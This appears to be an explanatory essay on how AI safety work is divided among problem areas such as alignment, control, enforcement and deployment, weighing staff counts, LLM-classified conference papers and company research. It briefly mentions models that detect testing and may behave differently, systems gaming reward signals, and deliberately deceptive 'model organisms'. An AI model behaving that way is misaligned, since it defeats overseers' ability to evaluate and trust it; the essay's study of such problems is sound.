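# How AI safety effort is divided among problem areas, and whether an agreed plan should set the division

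## What counts as AI safety work, and the proposal to plan it

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field work for companies, universities, government institutes and charities. Some try to train AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Others build safeguards around the systems in case that training fails, and others draft laws or negotiate agreements. Employers, funders and individual researchers decide separately which of these problems to fund or work on, and some people in the field argue that they should follow a shared plan instead.

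The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. They defend a broad definition that includes any project meant to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but in practice researchers often treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems and leave bias, privacy and misinformation at its margin. Where the boundary is drawn affects who works with whom, which researchers governments treat as experts, and how the field sets its priorities.

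The definition of AI safety also changes each area's share of the field. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to sort conference papers into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, while work on discrimination or privacy went to ethics. Silva calls these definitions the study's main design decision, because the model did not learn what safety means from the papers themselves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would put both kinds of work under safety. If 100 people work on alignment in a narrowly defined field of 400, their share is 25%. Widening the definition to include 600 more people who study bias, privacy and misinformation lowers that share to 10%, even though the same 100 people still work on alignment.

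### The problem areas

| Problem area | What the work is for | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend | Changing how a chatbot learns, so that it corrects a user's mistake instead of flattering the user |
| Control | Keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned | A second program that reads every command a coding agent issues and blocks the dangerous ones |
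| Evaluation | Finding out what a system can do and how it tends to behave | A trial of how much a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task |
| AI governance | Research, advocacy and official work on laws, standards, agreements and company rules | Drafting a law that obliges developers to report serious incidents |
| Enforcement | Detecting and penalising developers or states that break agreed safety rules | Inspecting a data centre for a forbidden training run |
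| Deployment problem | Getting everyone able to build dangerous AI to adopt safety measures, once these exist | Persuading a reluctant company to pay for a safer training method |
| Post-deployment research | Studying how AI systems behave and cause harm once the public uses them | Following teenagers who talk to companion chatbots |
| Societal resilience | Preparing society for failures and misuse that nobody prevented | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |

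Alignment and control both address the risk that an AI system has the wrong goals. Alignment researchers try to prevent this, and control researchers plan for the case where it happens anyway. Other kinds of work are harder to place. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might help one team train a more honest system and another team catch a dishonest one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists interpretability, alignment and control among the main lines of work that grew out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential agenda from 2016. That agenda named five problems: harmful side effects, systems that game their reward signal, supervision of tasks too large for humans to check in full, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. All five are technical, and none concerns getting developers to use the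 solutions.

A more recent classification comes from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sorted technical research into four groups: risk assessment, development, control, and societal resilience. Resilience became a separate group in the 2026 edition because incidents of misuse and malfunction kept growing despite prevention efforts. Alignment falls under development. "Control" is broader than in the table above, since it covers tools for monitoring and intervening in any system after its release, whether or not the system is misaligned. Counts of control researchers can therefore differ depending on which definition is used.

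The Singapore map covers research and is expressly not a policy document, so it has no separate group for enforcement. But its contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability.

### Two meanings of "deployment"

In *Racing through a minefield*, a blog post from December 2022, Holden Karnofsky used the term "deployment problem" for the question of what a company or government should do when it is about to build extremely powerful AI. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may get there first. Even if it builds a system that is both powerful and safe, others can go on building dangerous ones. The title compares this situation to a race across a minefield in which a single mine endangers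 all the runners.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divides the runners into cautious and incautious ones. The hope is that the cautious ones together always hold enough power to contain the rest, which means stopping them from releasing misaligned systems or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Six kinds of action might help:

- alignment research
- measuring and demonstrating the danger
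- deals to avoid races
- care over which information to share
- worldwide monitoring of AI projects
- the use of safe AI systems to defend against unsafe ones

Karnofsky argues that ordinary commercial incentives do not push companies hard enough towards most of this work. The problem would also remain after researchers learned how to build safe systems. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, many developers might be competing, and some could skip the extra effort.

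That broad definition of the deployment problem includes alignment research itself, which makes it useless as a category for counting. The narrower definition in the table works better. It covers getting everyone who could build dangerous AI to adopt existing safety measures. Enforcement deals with those who break the rules.

Post-deployment research studies AI systems that are already in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. The report uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement of the system from then on, from field studies to incident tracking. It gives practical reasons for monitoring. Laboratory tests cannot reproduce all the ways people use a product, and some models can detect when they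 are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point to harms that are discovered only once a system is in use. Lawsuits accuse Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, of encouraging self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with its bots. Studying those teenagers is post-deployment research, while trying to get every chatbot company to install the same protection is work on the deployment problem.

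Post-deployment research and the deployment problem overlap in places. Many businesses use a model through its programming interface, which may lack the consumer app's safeguards, and Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well those businesses add their own. A study of that would be post-deployment research that bears directly on the deployment problem. But much post-deployment research is about how products perform and how users fare, so a count that puts many papers under "deployment" may be a very poor guide to how many people work on adoption.

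### A call for one plan

In 2025 Brandon Riggs argued in *Why AI Safety Needs a Centralized Plan* that the field was neglecting the deployment problem because it had no common plan. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has strongly influenced AI safety. Riggs came from business strategy and was fairly new to full-time work in the field. At an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area the year before, Riggs had looked for the grand plan and spoken to about 30 people who worked on AI. They named no common plan, and many did not think of their own work as part of one. Riggs later spent months among researchers at the London Initiative for Safe AI and came away with the same impression.

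This evidence is thin because it comes from one newcomer's conversations, mostly at one event, with no fixed set of questions. Riggs found no complete plan that people had agreed on, but many plans existed. Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, read more than 50 for an overview last updated in June 2025. The complaint has lasted. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a long and detailed plan, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) still addressed readers who could not say what success would take.

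Riggs suggests that people in the field quickly test their own work by asking, "If we completely finish the project/aim we're working on, will AI be safe?"

If the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, found a training method that solved alignment, someone would still have to persuade OpenAI to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on new infrastructure, new data and retraining. Someone would also have to persuade Google to spend two or three years developing the new approach when it could carry on with its current one. Every other developer would have to invest in the change as well. People in the field call this extra money and time the alignment tax.

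Control has the same problem. If Redwood Research, a laboratory known for control work, devised a protocol that worked even on a superintelligent misaligned system, a developer that ignored it would still be as dangerous as before.

Suppose diplomats get the United States and China to agree to stop racing each other on AI. Someone would still have to check that both countries comply. Other states, and small groups with no government behind them, may also want the advantage for themselves.

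The test is strict enough to fail useful work. A brake engineer would fail the equivalent test for cars, because perfect brakes alone do not make a car safe, yet nobody would tell the engineer to stop. Enforcement work fails too, because inspectors with full powers but no working safety method could enforce little beyond a ban. A project's members can therefore learn from failing the test that they need partners, but not whether those partners exist. Riggs anticipates this objection and replies that technical researchers could in principle hand their results to policy people, but that this is very unlikely to work because the field seems to be missing implementation and enforcement. That reply depends on how many people do each kind of work, which 30 conversations cannot establish.

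Campaigners have also come to support the idea, through different reasoning. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* uses the example of evaluation, where testers might correctly identify dangerous behaviour in a model but nothing would stop the company from ignoring their report and continuing to build. If every plan leaves the hardest step to someone unnamed, nobody takes it. ControlAI has a stake in this conclusion because it is defending its own strategy, but that does not affect the logic.

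### From 5% to 33%

Riggs puts figures on the suspected gap to illustrate how a plan could guide people and money. With a plan, people might notice that "less than 5% of the AI Safety community" works on the deployment problem and on enforcement, when the share "should be closer to 33%". Riggs calls these "numbers thrown out arbitrarily" in the same sentence, so neither is an estimate.

The two figures are still useful because they are different kinds of claim. The 5% is descriptive, so somebody could check it by counting, after settling who belongs to the community, which jobs count as deployment or enforcement, and whether to count heads, papers, dollars or full-time equivalents. (A full-time equivalent is one person's whole working time, so a lawyer who spends one day a week on inspection rules is one head but a fifth of an equivalent.) The 33% is a normative claim about how people ought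 to divide their effort.

That leaves two questions. What are the real shares, and what could show that a share is wrong?

Even an accurate count of the people working on each problem could not confirm or refute the 33% figure. Neglectedness means how little effort an area receives relative to what it could usefully absorb, and a headcount doesn't measure that capacity. Suppose that 50 people out of 1,000 work on enforcement. If the open questions there could keep 60 specialists busy, the area is nearly full, but if a working inspection regime needs 500, it is severely understaffed. Neglectedness also depends on how many people will be able to build powerful AI. Riggs assumes that hundreds or even tens of thousands will. If only a handful of companies ever can, the deployment problem is smaller and the case for 33% is weaker.

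The average value of work in an area can also differ from its marginal value, which is the extra benefit from one more person or dollar. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good outcome requires both alignment and enforcement, which have independent chances of success of 50% and 20%. The chance of getting both is then 10%. Now ten people move from alignment to enforcement, lowering the chance for alignment to 49%. If the move raises the chance for enforcement to 22%, the joint chance rises to about 10.8% and the move was right. If it raises the chance for enforcement only to 20.2%, the joint chance falls to about 9.9% and the move was a mistake. The headcounts before and after the move would be the same in both cases.

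When both areas are necessary, as here, they are complements. If either one were enough, they would be substitutes, and the overall chance in the same example would start at 60%. The more successful version of the move would then raise it to only 60.2%, which is hardly enough to justify retraining ten people. So anyone who claims that 5% is too low is assuming something about how the areas combine, whether or not they say so.

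The count cannot show that a share is wrong, but an effective safety method that developers leave unused would be one sign. Bengio and colleagues describe something close to this in child safety, where the science is comparatively mature but protection is held back by poor standardisation, limited adoption, and safeguards that people can remove too easily. An extra person there may well do more good by getting companies to adopt a detection standard than by refining the detector. For loss of control, researchers still need evaluations that stay reliable when a model can tell it is being tested, and regulators cannot make companies use tests that do not yet exist. A single percentage for the whole field would average over these two situations.

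## Counting people and organisations

Riggs's 5% is a claim about people. The nearest thing the field has to a census is a pair of lists that Stephen McAleese posted online in September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were doing technical AI safety work and about 500 were doing non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 count was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

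McAleese found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. McAleese then estimated the number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) at each one from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and called the final figure "an intuitive guess". Where only some of the staff worked on safety, McAleese guessed the fraction. McAleese put each organisation in a single category, such as interpretability or evaluations, then added up the organisations that existed in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals.

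The technical totals fit an exponential curve, with organisations growing by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%. At that rate, the technical workforce doubles in a little under four years. The non-technical totals fit a straight line well, though growth picked up around 2023. McAleese puts non-technical growth at roughly 30% a year, which must be an average over some period because linear growth has no fixed percentage rate.

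These growth rates are less reliable than the 2025 headcounts, and they understate growth, because the model gives every organisation its 2025 size from its founding year onwards. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The model has about 50 people doing this kind of research in 2015, but one reader who was around then guessed there were at most 30. McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

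Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals has the opposite fault. Non-technical work seems to have grown fivefold in three years, but the newer list includes more organisations and sometimes counts the same one more generously. In 2022 McAleese settled on 4 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, after a reader objected to a higher figure. The 2025 table lists 25. The non-technical organisations that already existed in 2022 had 294 FTEs in 2025. That figure is probably too high for 2022, because some of them have hired since, but it suggests that the original count of 100 was too low. Non-technical work probably grew by more than two-thirds but less than fivefold.

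### What the rows add up to

The last line of the technical table gives 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, but the rows above it add up to 69 organisations and 629 FTEs. Most of the discrepancy comes from Apart Research, which runs research hackathons. The first version of the post listed it twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a reader asked about this, McAleese called it a mistake, and the revised table has one row with 30. McAleese corrected the FTE total in the text to 629 but left the old total under the table. Three of the organisations closed in 2024, and without their 25 FTEs the active total is 604. The non-technical list has a similar mismatch, with 500 FTEs in the text and 489 in the table. These errors amount to a few per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty in each row's estimate.

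McAleese shows the categories only as charts, but the rows are enough to work out each category's share.

| Category in McAleese's technical table | Active FTEs, 2025 | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | 5% |
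| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control | 11 | 2% |
| Ten smaller categories | 49 | 8% |

McAleese's text lists language-model safety among the three largest categories by both organisations and FTEs. This is correct for organisations, but it ranks fourth by FTEs, behind evaluations. The largest category is a catch-all for robustness, jailbreaks, the supervision of tasks too large for humans to check, and anything that was hard to classify. It includes all 30 of DeepMind's technical FTEs. Alignment has no row of its own because the categories mostly follow methods and types of system, so alignment researchers could be in nearly any of them.

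Assigning each organisation to a single category distorts the counts more than the arithmetic does. McAleese puts all 40 of Anthropic's technical FTEs under interpretability, where they make up a third of the total. Yet Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research agendas, lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which is called Interpretability. Others work on control, alignment evaluations, the model's character, safeguards against misuse, and model welfare. If 10 of the 40 FTEs were in interpretability, 10 in control and the rest in other areas, the interpretability count would fall from 122 to 92 and the control count would rise from 11 to 21.

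Of the large differences in the table, the one for control is the least trustworthy. The 11 FTEs listed for control are the 10 at Redwood Research and one at Luthien, a small organisation. Arb Research also names the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as doing control research. McAleese counts the institute's 50 technical FTEs under evaluations and OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety. So the 11 covers only organisations that specialise in control, and the number of people who work on it must be higher. If all of Anthropic's 40 worked on control, interpretability would still be the larger area, by 82 to 51. If the institute's 50 did too, control would be larger. Nobody proposes anything so extreme, but the ranking depends on what staff at a handful of large employers work on.

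Neither list can be used to test Riggs's figure of less than 5% for enforcement and the deployment problem. The non-technical table has no category for either. It lists 223 FTEs under governance, 161 under research and 79 under advocacy, with the remaining 26 in forecasting, whistleblower support and a watchdog. The share for enforcement depends heavily on how staff are classified. For example, McAleese lists 50 FTEs under governance for the European AI Office, which is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI law on the makers of general-purpose models. If all 50 count as enforcement, that office alone accounts for 4.6% of the combined active total of 1,093. If they stay under governance, enforcement has no recorded staff. Testing Riggs's figure would require going through the organisations one by one and dividing their staff by task.

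### Who the list leaves out

McAleese's readers raised two main objections, which push the totals in opposite directions. A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the post counts only people at organisations known for AI safety. It misses academics who work on the same problems without using the label, and many Chinese groups, including some that do use it. The entry for the researcher's own centre was also too low, at 10 FTEs instead of about 18. McAleese accepted the main point and considered adding an "other" category for people the count leaves out, such as someone who spends half the week on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods.

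Broad institutes can be overcounted instead. A Leverhulme Centre staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on the governance of very advanced AI, and expected the same of other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese offered to lower the figure. But this objection depends on a narrow definition of AI safety. Under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, much of the centre's other work on AI ethics would also count.

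Both objections suggest that the split between 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs understates the technical side. Another reader noted that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, as they would if earlier editions had missed people. If that pattern continued, the reader estimated, the true technical number would be 50% to 100% higher than the current figure, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that longer lists were one reason for the rise, but that the formula had also changed. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, whereas the 2025 model counts it at full size from the start. Part of the rise therefore doesn't come from adding overlooked people, and the reader's correction is probably too large.

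The definition of alignment can affect the count as much as missing organisations do. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output. At most large AI companies, the teams that turn raw models into products do this work. It counts as alignment under the usual definition, but much of it is also ordinary product development. Adding those 500 FTEs to McAleese's technical list would nearly double its total and make alignment by far the largest problem area.

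A count could also start from jobs instead of organisations. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, did this for people who develop AI in the United States. Its researchers defined AI development jobs, trained a classifier to find them in postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and found about 1.6 million. They then estimated the size of the workforce from a dataset of employee profiles. The same method could find safety researchers at employers missing from McAleese's list. However, it would need a definition of a safety job precise enough for a machine to apply, and a job advertised as "research engineer" may involve control one month and something else the next.

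### Safety staff inside the companies

The most uncertain entries in McAleese's lists are the large AI companies. Several readers thought the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. McAleese had estimated the numbers partly from published research, counting teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and admitted that this leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time.

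A later newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026), gave a much higher figure. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

McAleese counts only 105 FTEs at the first three of these companies, including 20 in governance, and does not list xAI. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 25 FTEs and Mentat cites about 200. The two counts probably include different jobs, since six months of hiring can hardly explain all of that gap. Olson calls the count "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that it leaves "safety" undefined. Safety jobs include alignment research, attacking a model to find its faults, and stopping customers from misusing it. Replacing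 McAleese's 105 with Olson's 373 would raise these companies' share of the whole field from 10% to 27%.

Arb Research gave upper limits for the share of staff on safety teams at five large AI companies, ranging from under 1% to under 5%. Olson's average fits within those limits but doesn't show how much the companies differ. Mentat mentions reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people.

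The share of a company's staff who work on safety can also mislead as a sign of its priorities, because it falls when the company hires more salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, the safety share drops from 5% to 3.3%, though the company has as many safety staff and other researchers as before. Comparing safety staff with the researchers who make models more capable would be a better measure of a company's priorities. Job openings can't replace a staff count, because a single posting can lead to ten hires or to none, as Epoch AI warns.

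### When AI does part of the research

Arb Research noted in 2025 that its staff percentages were "Not counting the AIs". That exclusion has since become more significant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI program that works through a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

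OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, about four times the August figure. Over 240 working days, that would come to $576,000 at list prices. Some researchers use up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). In a headcount, a researcher who uses $23,000 of AI a day counts the same as one who uses none.

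OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. Taken at face value, this means they valued six people with agents about as much as ten without. But the respondents already worked with agents every day at a company that sells them, and none of them had to make the trade.

Agents probably help some problem areas much more than others, so counting only people misstates each area's share of the effort as well as the total. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs that OpenAI's researchers gave them, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. The September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Much work on interpretability, control and evaluation consists of writing code and running experiments,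 which agents now do in large amounts. Someone who negotiates inspection rights or persuades a reluctant company to adopt a safeguard can use AI for reading and drafting, but the meetings still take human time. A small charity may also be unable to afford thousands of dollars of AI a day.

Suppose that 50 people work on alignment and 50 on enforcement. Each alignment researcher uses 5.7 agent-workdays a day, the October average for OpenAI's researchers, and the enforcement staff use none. If an agent-workday is worth a quarter of a human workday, alignment has the equivalent of about 121 workers, and its share of the effort rises from 50% to 71%. If an agent-workday is worth only a twentieth, the share is 56%. Both values are invented, and there is no good way yet to measure the real one.

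The Rundown AI notes that agents' running time measures activity and is a poor guide to quality, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. Success rates are a better guide. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though these figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

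Even with a good way to convert agents' work into an equivalent amount of human work, a record of what the agents worked on would be needed to calculate each problem area's share. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by phase of research, such as deciding what to do, building and running experiments, and communicating the results. Its figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure, and do not separate safety research from work to make models more capable.

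## Counting research papers

Counting papers can find researchers whom lists of safety organisations miss, because a paper has a topic, a date and named authors wherever they work. In 2026 a small team with a grant from BlueDot Impact built a tracker of every main-conference paper since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) were about AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

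Nobody read all those papers. A language model sorted them, and the totals depend on its instructions as well as its mistakes.

### How a language model sorts papers

The team gave the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, each paper's title and abstract. The model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It then put each safety paper in one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper. The tracker's website shows the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can look for mistakes.

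Earlier counts used cruder signals. CSET used a map that groups papers by their citation links, then looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal instead of having programmers fix it in advance. A young area may have too few papers to form a cluster. Keywords are easier to use but let in a lot of irrelevant work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* began with 102,329 papers and a list of 114 safety terms. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the terms caught 91% of those about safety but also 41% of those that were not. A language model then screened all the papers that had matched a safety or ethics term and removed nearly half.

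A language model does better because it can use context. "Alignment" may mean lining up two medical images, and "bias" is also a term in statistics. But safety papers are a small minority at these conferences, so even a low error rate can distort the count. Suppose 60 of 1,000 papers are about safety, and a model identifies 54 of them but also labels 2% of the other 940 as safety papers. It would count 73 safety papers, about 19 of them wrongly, for a share of 7.3% instead of 6%.

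The best evidence on the size of these errors is Silva's count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, published in November 2026. Silva used a model to classify the papers in two stages. In the first, the model kept anything doubtful, which left 3,172 papers in the safety class. In the second, it reread those papers with longer instructions and dropped any in which safety was only a side note, which removed nearly a third and left 2,182. If Silva had stopped after the first stage, safety's share would have been 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year.

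Silva also ran a second model from a different family on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage. On whether its concern was central enough, they agreed 85% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. About three-quarters of the papers passed that test, so two models guessing in those proportions would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

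κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The models were less than halfway from there to perfect agreement.

One of the study's two authors then judged the disagreements between the models by hand. At the first stage, the author agreed with the study's model in only 12 of 30 cases, and all 18 errors were papers that the model had kept but should have dropped. On centrality, the author agreed with it in 29 of 34 cases. These checks cover only papers on which the models disagreed, so they cannot reveal errors that both models made.

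Other databases built like this have similar weaknesses. The developer of *The Guardrail*, a website that collects safety papers, warns of false positives and negatives, and that others may not agree with its categories. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* complained that its single category for adversarial robustness covered several quite different kinds of attack.

The definition of safety can change the count much more than these errors do. Silva looked up 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety. In the first stage of the new study, only 27% of them were classed as safety, while 31% were classed as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. *Mind the Gap!* counts robustness, uncertainty and all kinds of explanation as safety, but Silva's narrower definition does not.

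Some definitions are wider still. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, includes any research on getting AI systems to do their jobs in real-world conditions with few side effects (*How we define AI safety tools*). A study of why an image classifier misreads scans from a new hospital would qualify. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. It also put a method for training language models to follow instructions under "lack of control enforcement", although most people in the field would call it alignment.

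Silva's subject is anti-Black racism, and the study shows how a definition can exclude a harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. This is partly because the instructions assign most work on social bias to the ethics class. But Silva also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class, and only three of 254 papers about race described the racial harm in safety terms.

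### Two counts of the conferences

The tracker and Silva's study arrive at very similar shares.

| Year | Safety papers in the tracker (three conferences) | Safety papers in Silva's count (ten conferences) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The agreement between the two counts is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both teams used models from the DeepSeek family and nearly the same four classes. The two models were also mostly sorting the same papers, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 61% of Silva's 2025 sample. The agreement shows that a second team can reproduce the figure under a narrow definition of safety, but it isn't evidence that the definition is right.

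The growth is hard to dispute. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS 2026. The number of safety papers rose more than 100-fold, but their share rose only 25-fold because the conferences also grew a great deal. In both counts, the share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

The next table turns the tracker's subdomains into percentages and sets them beside Silva's.

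| Subdomain | Papers in the tracker | Share of 2,328 | Share in Silva's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
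| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| All others | 18 | 0.8% | 5.3% |

Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The two counts give very different shares for each area, but in both counts the two areas together make up 25% of safety papers. The models evidently identified the same body of work but divided it differently between the two categories. The gap of seven percentage points between the two studies' figures for red-teaming is therefore not evidence about what researchers do.

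The counts also differ for the early years. Adversarial robustness was the largest area in the tracker from 2020 to 2022, but work on understanding models made up 56% of safety papers in Silva's count for 2020. Silva's instructions put attacks on narrow image classifiers in the reliability class, which probably explains much of the difference.

An area's share of papers can fall without people leaving it. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its output barely changed, from about six papers to eight, but other areas grew. Work on understanding models also lost share, from 56% to 33%, although it grew from about 19 papers to more than 400.

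Much of this growth came from outside the organisations on a staff list. The tracker's makers searched the safety papers for a set list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a link for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had such a link, compared with only 150 of the 954 retrievable papers in 2026. The search covered only first-page affiliations and the start of the acknowledgements, so the real numbers of linked papers are somewhat higher. Even so, a plan that every dedicated safety organisation adopted would directly reach the researchers behind only a minority of these papers.

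Rankings of institutions depend on the same choices. When the tracker's makers credited each paper to the organisation that led it, the top three were MATS (a mentoring programme for new researchers) with 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. When they counted every paper with at least one author from each company, Google DeepMind had 107 and OpenAI 74. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses the wider definition and counts any institution, puts Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top and Tsinghua University fifth.

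### What companies choose to publish

Conference totals mix academics with company researchers, who have different reasons for picking a topic. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked only at companies. They wanted to help charities and governments avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

Researchers collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by hand, using a language model to check the sorting. The papers fell into nine approaches. Of the 80, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The other five approaches shared the remaining 11. Two further approaches, control and the safety of systems of several interacting AIs, had no papers.

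Some research is never made public, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company gains from each approach in reputation, regulatory compliance, and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three because it makes a chatbot much more helpful and less likely to insult a customer or give illegal advice. A company gains little from "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive so that they can study the problem safely. News of a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage new rules, and in court it might count as proof that the company knew of a danger. The model itself has little commercial use.

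From this they predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design" (which looks for alternatives to today's way of building AI) would progress slowly without outside money. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control if outsiders first showed that it was promising. That prediction has held up, since all three companies were doing control research by 2025. One reader had asked why control was not among the neglected approaches, since it had no papers and the analysis found hardly any commercial benefit in it. Delaney and colleagues answer in the report that they found nothing about control that conflicts with a company's interests. But a lack of conflict is a weak reason to expect research, and the incentives analysis leaves a lot to judgement.

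It is also hard to tell from paper counts whether a company's research reflects its incentives or its history. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic. Its rivals have similar customers and regulators, so Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and past may explain its interest better than incentives do.

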